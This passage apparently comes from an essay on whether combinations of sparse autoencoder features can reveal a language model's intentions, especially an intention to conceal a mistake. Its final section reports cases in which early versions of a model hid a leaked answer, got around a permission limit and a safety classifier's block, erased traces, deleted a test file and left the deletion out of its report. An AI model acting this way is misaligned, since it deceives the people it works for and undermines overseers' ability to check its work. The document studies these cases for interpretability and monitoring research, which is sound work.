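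Clarke and colleagues picked out these examples by looking through clusters by hand, and they found the clusters in Gemma 2 2B harder to interpret. Their method also left out features that plainly belonged. For example, one cluster covered the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one", because the feature for "one" was rarely active with the others. Most features in the clusters made sense individually, and the combination usually added a modest amount to what they conveyed separately.

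### "Both" or "either"

The ambiguous clusters matter because, under the hypothesis about mental states, a list of active features means "this and that". Suppose a user asks the coding assistant, "Why is the settings file gone?" Somebody might have hidden the file or deleted it by accident. If the model represents both possibilities, "concealment" and "mistake" could both be active. A researcher who joined them with "and" would infer an intention to conceal a mistake, even though the two features belonged to alternative explanations.

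Clarke and colleagues suggest that features might also be active together when a model is considering two courses of action. "Concealment" and "confession" would then both be active because the assistant has not chosen between them, not because they are parts of one state of mind.

Researchers can tell the readings apart by adding context that resolves the ambiguity. Once the user says that the file vanished during a routine clean-up, "concealment" should fade if the features meant "either" and stay if they meant "both". The size of the SAE may also help. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this, but they expect clusters that combine meanings to shrink in larger SAEs, while clusters that mark ambiguity might grow because a larger SAE has room for more possible meanings.

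Features can also overlap because they represent nearly the same thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that about 1,700 features of an SAE for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest neighbour in a hierarchy of concepts. Many of these may be duplicates. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which specific features are active together with a general one but rarely with each other. In the coding example, "mistake" might be the general feature and "deleted the wrong file" a specific one, so seeing both active would add little to seeing "deleted the wrong file" alone.

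A low overlap isn't conclusive either, since SAEs sometimes merge features that tend to be active together, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates.

### Groups of features that change the answer

Co-occurrence alone can't show whether a group of features does anything. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used co-activation to find groups of features and then intervened on them. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs that had 16,384 features per layer. To find the groups, which they call modules or components, they took these steps:

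1. Give the model a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", after three examples with other countries.
2. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on some token.
3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
4. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and any feature left without links.
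5. Treat each connected group as a module.

This kind of co-activation differs from the one Clarke and colleagues measured. The links run from layer to layer, so a module may follow one concept through the network instead of combining several concepts at one moment. The prompts are also short, and if two features are active only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent. The modules are therefore interesting because of the interventions.

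Deng and colleagues tested three tasks: naming the capital, currency and language of ten countries; translating 11 English words into three languages; and changing eight verbs in five ways, such as putting them in the past tense. For most prompts, ablating two or three of the modules changed the model's predictions much more than ablating any of the others. For country facts, they picked the modules whose ablation changed the answer in the most sensible way. For the other tasks, they had to merge several modules for each word or relation.

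Labels often didn't help with this. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some of the modules for "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland. This makes it harder to avoid the search problem by choosing a fixed set of features in advance from their labels.

The effects of ablation were specific to the module removed. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, with Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. Without the capital module, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6%, below "the" and "China".

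Deng and colleagues steered the model by ablating the module for a concept or relation in the prompt and amplifying the module for a different one. They could change the concept (China to Nigeria), the relation (currency to capital) or both. When they changed both in a prompt about China's currency, the model's top answer was "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, at 70%. When they changed the concept to Nigeria and the relation to language, it was "English", at 96%. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model produced the intended new answer.

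| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one feature per concept or relation | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Country facts, in the larger Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Making both changes at once worked, which is the best evidence here that groups of features can combine. For country facts, the 90% success rate is about what we would expect if the two changes worked independently (0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89), so the modules didn't interfere with each other. Neither "Nigeria" nor "capital" is enough on its own to produce "Abuja", so later parts of the network must have used the two together.

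Steering with whole modules also works more often than steering with single features. When Deng and colleagues steered with only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect for each concept and relation, the success rate fell by 13 percentage points for concepts, 10 for relations and 15 for both together. They conclude that populations of features represent each concept. That may be right, but a single feature that succeeds 83% of the time already accounts for most of the effect, and amplifying many features pushes the activations further than amplifying one by the same proportion. To test whether the larger push explains the difference, a joint steering experiment would need a comparison group of unrelated features that pushes the activations equally far.

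The modules for country facts were specific. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on country facts that involved neither the same country nor the same relation, and at 93% on translation. The verb modules were much less specific, and ablating them cut accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%. Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense hardly ever worked.

The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the modules by hand and used the steering strengths that worked best. Changing the country succeeded 96% of the time at the best strength but only 54% at twice that strength. But they tested the modules on prompts worded differently from the ones used to find them, so the modules don't depend on one phrasing.

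These modules concern facts and words, not attitudes. The modules for China and "capital" could be active whether the model believes that Beijing is the capital or plans to lie about it. The task also avoids the binding problem, since each prompt has one country and one relation, which can combine in only one way.

Researchers would need prompts that vary the attitude but keep the content the same to apply the method to attitudes. For example, one user might hope that a file is gone while another fears that it is. If the prompts yielded separate modules for hoping and fearing, swapping them should change the model's prediction of what the user will do next. This test would still concern the user's attitudes. To study the model's own attitudes, researchers would have to put it in situations where it forms an intention, which is much harder to arrange than a question about a capital city.

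## Whether sparse features are the right units

Counting co-active features, ablating them and steering with them all start from the features an SAE happened to learn. If the network doesn't use those features in its own computation, a combination of them may reflect the SAE's training more than the model's intentions, even if the count is right and every label is accurate. Researchers have tested in several ways whether networks use these features, and most of the results are evidence against it.

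### Fusing two features into one

The penalty in an SAE's loss gives it a reason to fuse features that are usually active together. Suppose a model represents a mistake by the direction (1, 0) and concealment by the direction (0, 1). When both are present at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds this vector exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points diagonally, along (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, but it needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. (Researchers usually fix the length of every feature's direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by pairing long directions with small strengths.)

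Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 tokens, the model represents both a mistake and concealment on 90 tokens, only a mistake on 10 and only concealment on another 10. The two concepts have a Jaccard overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. An SAE with room for three features can lower its total penalty from 200λ to about 147λ by learning "mistake", "concealment" and the diagonal feature, and activating only the diagonal one when both concepts are present. Its "mistake" and "concealment" features are then never active on the same token, so their measured overlap is zero. The more reliably two concepts occur together, the more the SAE can lower its penalty by fusing them, so the strongest co-occurrence in the model can be absent from the feature counts.

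In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) showed that trained SAEs can learn pairs of features instead of the individual features. Their toy network had two dimensions and stored four features in two groups. Every input contained one feature from each group, as a picture might contain one colour and one shape. When the two features always had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found even a single true feature, and the rest learned pairs. This error is understandable because those inputs provided no basis for separating the features. But the SAEs learned pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently. When 75% of the inputs contained just one feature, some SAEs found the true features and others still didn't.

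This network was tiny, with as many colour-shape pairs as individual features. With more colours and shapes, each pair would be rarer, and Anders and colleagues expect that SAEs would then learn the individual features. An intention to hide a mistake may fall between these two cases, because its parts are common separately but occur together in certain situations.

Fusion can hide a real combination, which is a problem for the set version, and it also creates false support for the single-feature version. If a researcher ablated the diagonal feature and the assistant stopped hiding its mistake, the intention would seem to be a single unit, even though the ablation had removed two concepts.

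### Silencing the general feature

Absorption is a related fault that affects a general concept and a specific one. Suppose "deleted the wrong file" adds the direction (0, 1) and never occurs without "mistake", which is still (1, 0). Tokens about the deleted file then have the activation vector (1, 1), and tokens about other mistakes have (1, 0). For a vector with entries x₁ and x₂, the SAE can compute its two features like this:

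- "mistake" = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- "deleted the wrong file" = ReLU(1.41 x₂)

If the specific feature points diagonally, the SAE rebuilds both vectors exactly and avoids the penalty for activating two features at once. The strengths of the general and specific features are 1 and 0 on (1, 0), and 0 and 1.41 on (1, 1). The specific feature has absorbed the general concept, so the "mistake" feature is inactive on exactly those tokens where the mistake is a deleted file.

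Suppose the model represents a mistake on 50 of 1,000 tokens, and 20 of those involve the wrong file. "Mistake" is then present whenever "wrong file" is, so the true lift is 20, the highest possible for a concept as common as "mistake". In the SAE, the features for these two concepts are never active together, so the measured lift is zero and "mistake" would seem to be absent whenever "wrong file" is present.

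*A is for Absorption* measured how often this happens to features for a word's first letter, which should be active on every word that starts with that letter. Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in those with larger dictionaries. On the same benchmark, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a mean absorption rate of 37% for a standard SAE on GPT-2 Small and 24% for one on Mistral-7B. When they compared five standard designs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same training data for each, the rates ranged from 11% to 55%.

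This problem most affects the indicator reading, in every version that requires several features to be active. An alarm that requires "concealment", "mistake", "assistant" and "user" would not go off when the assistant hides a deleted file, because "mistake" would be inactive. A probe for the direction (1, 0) would avoid this problem because it would give (1, 1) and (1, 0) the same score.

### Different dictionaries, different features

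If SAEs discovered the network's own parts, a larger SAE should find the same parts as a smaller one, plus others. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from one SAE to another. They used eight SAEs for a layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing that information, and if the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated information already there.

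They found both kinds of feature. Some duplicates were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE, as when one feature splits into several. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them, as "red" and "circle" might become "red circle".

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So the same thought about Einstein could be one active feature in a large dictionary and several in a small one. This weakens the constitutive reading of both the single-feature and set versions, because the number of parts in a model's thought shouldn't depend on the dictionary size a researcher chose. The indicator reading still holds as long as researchers say which dictionary they used.

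Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features, because training starts from random numbers that depend on an arbitrary "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, had just 30% of their features in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few were near that average. Many reappeared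 in nearly all of the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Removing the features that hardly ever reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for how rarely they were active. The labels for these unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

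A combination of features is less likely to reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed than any single feature in it. If a researcher picks four features at random and each has a 75% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 32%. At 30% each, it is below 1%, and at 95% or more each, it is at least 81%. A claim about a combination is therefore much safer if it uses only features that also appear with other seeds. Testing how well an SAE performs can't replace this check because, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

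As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise, but the individual directions within that region differed. Different sets of directions can correctly describe the same region, so it would be a mistake to treat one SAE's directions as the units that make it up.

Researchers can also push an SAE towards simpler features. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a second SAE alongside the first and penalized the first whenever the second could easily rebuild the first's feature directions from a few shared parts. On GPT-2 Large, this split some features that had mixed several meanings. For example, a feature for "too" became one for "too hot" and another for "me too". Descriptions also fitted the features slightly better on average, with the score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.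 But only 51.6% of matched features improved, so the typical feature barely changed.

The new penalty also lowered the average correlation between features' activity by 7.5%, while the language model stayed the same. Some of the co-occurrence in an ordinary SAE must therefore come from how the SAE divides up the activations. A combination that disappears under a slightly different SAE training objective is a poor candidate for one of the model's mental states.

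### When features tile a curve

The SAEs so far all assign each feature a single direction, but some things that models represent need more than one. Dalili and Mahdavi describe findings by Engels and colleagues that days, years and colours have circular representations. This makes sense for days of the week, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, but a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart.

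Suppose a model places the seven days evenly round a circle of radius 1. Each day is then a single position, described by two coordinates. An SAE could use features that point along the two axes, but the sparsity penalty for a position halfway between them would be 1.41λ, compared with λ for one feature that points directly at the position. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for each stretch of the circle, an arrangement researchers call tiling.

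A tiled circle can look like a meaningful combination. If the model processes a sentence about midnight between Monday and Tuesday, it might represent a position halfway between the two days. An SAE with one feature per day can reconstruct this position by activating "Monday" and "Tuesday" at a strength of about 0.55 each. The list of active features then shows two concepts, although the model represents only one position. As the position moves towards Tuesday, the "Monday" feature weakens and the "Tuesday" feature strengthens, which is also what the graded version predicts for a combination. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the features for "some of" and "all of" weakened as the other strengthened, so they too could be two tiles on a single scale of quantity.

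The same could happen with intentions. Suppose the coding assistant represents how open it means to be as a position on a curve from full confession to complete silence, and an SAE covers the curve with features labelled "confession", "tact" and "concealment". "Tact" and "concealment" would often be active together, both labels would make sense, and steering with either would change the summary. A researcher might conclude that the assistant had formed an intention out of tact and concealment, when it had settled on a point between them. Tiling therefore counts against the set version, because the active features are not parts of the state. The graded version does better, since the features' relative strengths still give the position, but a threshold on each feature would be arbitrary.

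Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if a feature has D dimensions and an SAE can use only one direction at a time, the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε for activations of size t grows at least in proportion to (t/ε)^(D − 1). For a circle, an SAE with evenly spaced directions needs 32 of them to keep the error below 10% of the radius and 63 to keep it below 5%. For an ordinary sphere, halving the error takes about four times as many directions. In their simulations, five standard SAE designs spread a circle, a sphere and a helix over tens to hundreds of features.

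One proposed design, the "subspace-aware" sparse autoencoder (SAE), uses small groups of directions as its units. It limits how many groups are active but doesn't penalize the strengths within a group, so one group can cover a whole circle. With half the training data, this design cut mean absorption from 37% to 7% on GPT-2 and from 24% to 18% on Mistral-7B. Its features were about as easy to interpret as those of the best standard designs. With these units, a mental state might be an active group together with a position inside it, which an ordinary list of features can't express.

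### Looking for beliefs in triangles

A position in a subspace can also represent uncertainty. For example, a model might assign probabilities to whether the user, the assistant or an automatic clean-up deleted a file. These three probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one explanation and the centre represents equal probabilities. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences develop triangles of this kind, which researchers call belief geometries. Here, as in the work of Ehrlich and colleagues, "belief" means only a set of probabilities.

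*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searches for belief geometries in Gemma 2 9B. Levinson grouped SAE features with related directions, fitted triangles and similar shapes to the activations each group produced, and kept 13 promising groups. For comparison, he also formed groups of features at random, and three of these passed the same screening.

However, features could cover a triangle by each responding to one region, with no mixture of possibilities behind them. Levinson reasoned that, if so, the best single feature should predict the model's next token as well as position in the triangle does. He compared the two on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied the most. Position did better in five of the 13 real groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and in none of the three random groups.

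This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Even if random groups passed as often as real ones, there would be a 23% chance that none of the three random groups would pass. A position in a triangle also takes two independent numbers to specify, so its advantage over a single feature may only show that two numbers predict better than one. The group with the clearest advantage had 26 features and no consistent meaning, and Levinson acknowledges that it might mix several distinctions unrelated to a belief.

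Steering also worked well in only one group, which seemed to track grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. Steering towards a corner scored 0.42 for producing matching text, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right. They are a reason to take seriously the idea that a belief is a position defined by several features together, but they don't yet show that a commercial language model has such beliefs.

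### What random dictionaries can do

If an SAE with random parts produces equally readable labels, then readable labels are very weak evidence that an SAE has found something real.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that SAEs can have features with plausible descriptions even when the language model has random weights. This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which words it received. A feature can respond to those words in a way that people find meaningful, even though the network has learned nothing.

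Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features were known. They placed 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on the resulting data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the designs found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, found 43%.

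The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. An intention to hide a mistake is probably rare in the text used to train an SAE, so the features that matter most for detecting it may be the ones the SAE is least likely to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three partly random versions. One had random feature directions that never changed. Another could adjust its random directions, but only slightly. In the third, the part that decides when each feature is active stayed random apart from its thresholds. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well as the fully trained ones:

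| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second version's directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is more than "slightly", so it did learn something. But a turn of that size is probably not enough to reach the true features. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. If their starting directions were spread evenly, the one nearest to a given true feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Turning 37 degrees towards the true feature would raise this to about 0.67, just short of the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match.

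The last row of the table matters most for the hypothesis. The main evidence that features are more than labels has been that changing a feature produces the intended change in the output. If partly random features pass the same test, a successful intervention doesn't show that the network uses that feature as a unit. The causal claim can still be true, because pushing the activations in the feature's direction does change the answer. The constitutive reading loses much of its support in all four versions.

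These baselines show that we can't tell from four standard scores whether an SAE has found the right features. They don't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and a more demanding test might distinguish trained SAEs from the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which SAEs generalized poorly or did badly on practical tasks. These results challenge the indicator reading in particular. If the aim is only to detect a state, a simple probe trained on labelled examples is the obvious alternative, so a combination of features has to be at least as accurate or offer something else, such as finding states that nobody thought to label.

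### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a perfect set of labels would describe only the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs. To see how much the rest matters, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. For the ordinary SAE that Levinson trained on GPT-2 Large, the model's loss rose by 2.5%, from 3.47 to about 3.56. His SAE with simpler features raised it by 3.1%.

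The 2.5% rise in loss is an average over all kinds of text. The average would be the same if the reconstruction made no difference on 99% of tokens and added 8.7 to the loss on the other 1%, which would cut the probability of the correct next word on those tokens by a factor of about 6,000. No one has shown that the damage is this concentrated, but an intention that appears only occasionally could disappear from the reconstruction with almost no effect on the average.

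Some of the missing part is also information that the SAE lacks altogether, as Leask and colleagues found with their smaller SAEs.

An active combination may still be a good sign of an intention, but its absence is poor evidence that the model has no such intention. Clamping makes this worse because it leaves the reconstruction error in place. If part of the intention to hide a mistake is in the reconstruction error, ablating every relevant feature might not stop the model from hiding the mistake, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that those features played no role.

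### Intentions without features

A more general doubt is whether everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each of which stands for something people can name. This view is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. The evidence for many individual features supports only the weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions. SAEs can't show whether networks represent everything this way, because they describe any activation as a sum of directions even if the network doesn't use them.

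Some steps in a computation may also have no natural name. When someone adds two long numbers, the digits they carry are essential but appear in neither the question nor the answer. A network could have features like this, and a researcher who looked only at the text that activated them would find them meaningless.

A network may not need a feature for everything it can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation from tacit representation, in which a system acts as though it followed a rule but has no internal item that stands for the rule. Some tacit knowledge is unavoidable, because a system that had to represent every rule it followed would also have to represent how to apply each rule, and so on without end.

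The coding assistant might hide its mistake tacitly, with no feature or combination of features representing that goal. It might have one tendency to leave embarrassing details out of summaries, another to keep answers consistent with what it said earlier, and another to avoid commands that would expose a problem. If these tendencies reliably kept the user from finding out and adapted when circumstances changed, they would play much of the same role as an intention. This possibility threatens the causal and constitutive readings of all four versions, because there would be no combination to ablate and none for the intention to be identical with.

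Tacit representation seems most plausible for standing habits and skills, which may exist only in the weights. Explicit representation seems more plausible for an intention that the assistant forms during a session and then uses to choose words, commands and later answers, because different parts of the computation must draw on the same information. Claude's plan to write "rabbit", for example, was explicitly represented.

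### Useful without being basic

Defenders of sparse features can point out that many have strong and specific effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted these effects from the model's weights alone. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that converts activations into next-token scores, to find which tokens the feature should promote. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer".

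They then ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. For each feature, they also ablated a second one that was active on the same token and pushed the activations equally far, but whose top tokens had nothing in common. Ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its predicted token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median changes were 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for the others.

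This is good evidence that single features have causal effects, since it rules out the explanation that any push of the same size would have the same effect. But it covers only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models, using cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. It also concerns effects on individual words. A feature that makes "frozen" more likely does affect the model's output, but this doesn't show that four features can jointly keep a user from discovering a mistake.

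A second reply is that SAEs can be improved. In artificial data, the TopK design recovered far more of the true features than the other designs tested, and subspace-aware SAEs had less absorption. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so features can be made more stable with little loss of accuracy. Such improvements make it more reasonable to trust a combination that appears across several designs and seeds. But its reappearance doesn't prove that the features are the network's own parts, because SAEs trained with the same penalty can share its faults, as when they all fuse the same two concepts.

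The most convincing reply is to give up the claim that features are basic. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task. On this view, "concealment" and "mistake" can be useful without being basic, just as lines of longitude help people find places without being physical parts of the Earth. This view is enough to support the indicator reading, and a causal reading that claims only that changing the features changes the behaviour.

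The structured version can also replace SAE features with better units. Feng and Steinhardt found their binding labels without an SAE, so faults in SAEs don't weaken the evidence for them. If a model binds "assistant" to the role of deceiver, both could be directions found with probes, or positions in a subspace. The intention to deceive would then still be a structured combination, but not of sparse features.

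## Features active while a model concealed what it did

Sparse features can be useful signs of what a model is doing even if they aren't the network's basic parts. Anthropic used them this way when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public report on its abilities and risks, describes rare cases in which early versions broke a rule and then hid that they had done so. The researchers examined which features were active in these cases and concluded that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". This is the most direct use so far of co-active features to infer a model's intentions.

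If a model is aware that it is deceiving someone and goes ahead anyway, it most likely intends to deceive them. Awareness is not quite the same as intention, because to intend something, the model must also settle on an aim and organize the means to it.

### How Anthropic chose the features

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through a version of the model from post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The researchers listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognizing that a situation is a test) and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). They found features for these concepts with an automated pipeline that built contrasting pairs of examples. They later added features that had stood out to them in individual transcripts.

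They then monitored the model's training as follows:

1. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals.
2. Find the highest strength that each chosen feature reaches anywhere in a transcript.
3. Flag the transcript if that strength is in the 99th percentile compared with a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
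5. Filter the rest for concerning behaviour and review the worst cases by hand.

Each flag depends on a single feature, and these steps don't measure which features are active together. The combinations that Anthropic reports therefore come from people reading transcripts afterwards. The threshold also produces many flags by design. If the list had 50 features whose peaks were independent, step 3 would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts for at least one of them. Claude and the human reviewers therefore do most of the work of separating misconduct from everything else.

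### The leaked answer

In the clearest episode, the model was told to estimate a number without reading certain database records that contained the answer. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active as it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident.

Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. A feature labelled "point of no return" was active when the model said that it now had the data. The model then wrote in its reasoning that it hadn't meant to see the answer. Features for rationalizing theft and for "just following orders" were active on this passage, and the researchers inferred that the model regarded its explanation as something of an excuse.

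Finally, the model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious, and wrote that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did this.

Anthropic examined one other cover-up in this way. The model got around a limit on its permissions and removed the traces, and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were again active.

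The inference about the excuse is hard to reconcile with the inference about the accident. If the query was an accident, the model's explanation was true, so features for excuses were active on a true statement. The model may still have been using the accident to excuse what it did next, but the features alone can't show this.

Anthropic gives a second account of what seems to be the same episode, in which the model tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. A model that does this may be trying not to use the answer while still hiding that it saw it, whereas a model that copies the answer intends to pass it off as its own work. Features for cheating, privileged information and avoiding suspicion could be active in both cases, so knowing that they were active isn't enough to tell which intention the model had.

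### From active features to awareness

Anthropic's conclusion that the model was aware of its deception needs at least four premises:

- The features' labels are right.
- The features concern the model's own action, and not just the subject of the text.
- The features add something to what the model wrote.
- The features would not have been active together if the model had been acting honestly.

The interpretation of a transcript can depend heavily on how a feature's label is worded, as one of the flagged transcripts shows. A task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered it. Anthropic treated this as a sign that the model represented bypassing an implied restriction as morally wrong. A label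 such as "doing something other than what was asked" would fit this case at least as well and sound far less serious.

It can be hard to tell whether a feature concerns the model's own action. Anthropic's step for discarding fiction shows that this problem arises in practice, and an earlier Anthropic system card has a section headed "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". The problem is smaller in the leaked-answer episode than in most, because there is no fictional character or other party whose cheating the features could be about. But an honest analyst who had stumbled on the answer would also think about how having it might look to others. A feature for avoiding suspicion could be active during that thought, before the analyst had decided whether to hide anything.

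In the same episode, the features reveal little that the text doesn't. The model wrote that it wanted its interval to look plausible, so a reader could work out what it was doing without an SAE. The features may have been active simply because the sentence was about looking plausible. Features are more informative when the text doesn't show what the model is doing.

In one such case, a safety classifier blocked something the model was trying to do. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned a way around it. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active, although the plan's wording mentioned none of these. But another of Anthropic's tools suggested that the model saw its workaround as legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong. This appears to be one of the three episodes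 covered by the general conclusion about deception, but the detailed analysis supports only a weaker claim in this case.

Another case closely resembles the coding assistant that hides a deleted file. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and left out the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active as it deleted the file, even though the model had written that it wasn't breaking the rule. Because the concealment came later, in the report, the feature's activity is evidence that the model represented breaking a rule, but much weaker evidence about whether it meant to keep the user from finding out.

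Selection is a problem for the last premise because the researchers knew what the model had done when they chose which active features to describe, and a long transcript has many to choose from. They examined two cover-ups from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where automated monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million. They give no figure for how often the same features are active together in ordinary sessions.

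When cover-ups are this rare, using the combination of features as an alarm could produce mostly false alarms, even if the combination seldom appears in ordinary sessions. Suppose it appears in every cover-up and in one ordinary session in 10,000. In a million sessions with one cover-up, there would be about 101 alarms, and only one would be correct. This doesn't invalidate interpreting the combination as concealment in a known cover-up, where the behaviour is also evidence, but it limits the combination's use for detecting unknown ones.

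### When the features are missing

Anthropic reads the query as an accident because certain features weren't active. But a feature can also be missing because of absorption or gaps in the SAE. With the deleted test, for example, the SAE gave no sign that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the deletion, although another method suggested that it was. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

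So they took missing features as evidence of innocence in one episode and as a fault of the SAE in another. This is partly defensible, because the SAE clearly had features for cheating in the leaked-answer episode: they became active as soon as the answer appeared. Their absence a few steps earlier is therefore more informative than the absence of a grader feature that the SAE may never have learned. It is still weak evidence, because a plan to peek at the answer might involve features for searching or curiosity instead of cheating. A better reason to believe the model came across the answer by accident is that it was debugging something else at the time.

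### A model that puts activations into words

The method that picked up thoughts about a grader was the activation verbalizer, a language model that takes a single activation vector and writes a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train one. A second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If h is the vector, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training makes this error small:

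error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models start as copies of the model under study, so the verbalizer already has much of that model's knowledge. The researchers first train them on text summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector accurately. The trained pairs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

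For the leaked answer, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". These look far more like entries in Chalmers's thought log than any list of features does, because they specify an agent, an aim and a reason. The structured version of the hypothesis needs relations like those between them. But the verbalizer can write a complete sentence when the activation contains only some of its parts, and fill in the rest from learned patterns of human behavior.

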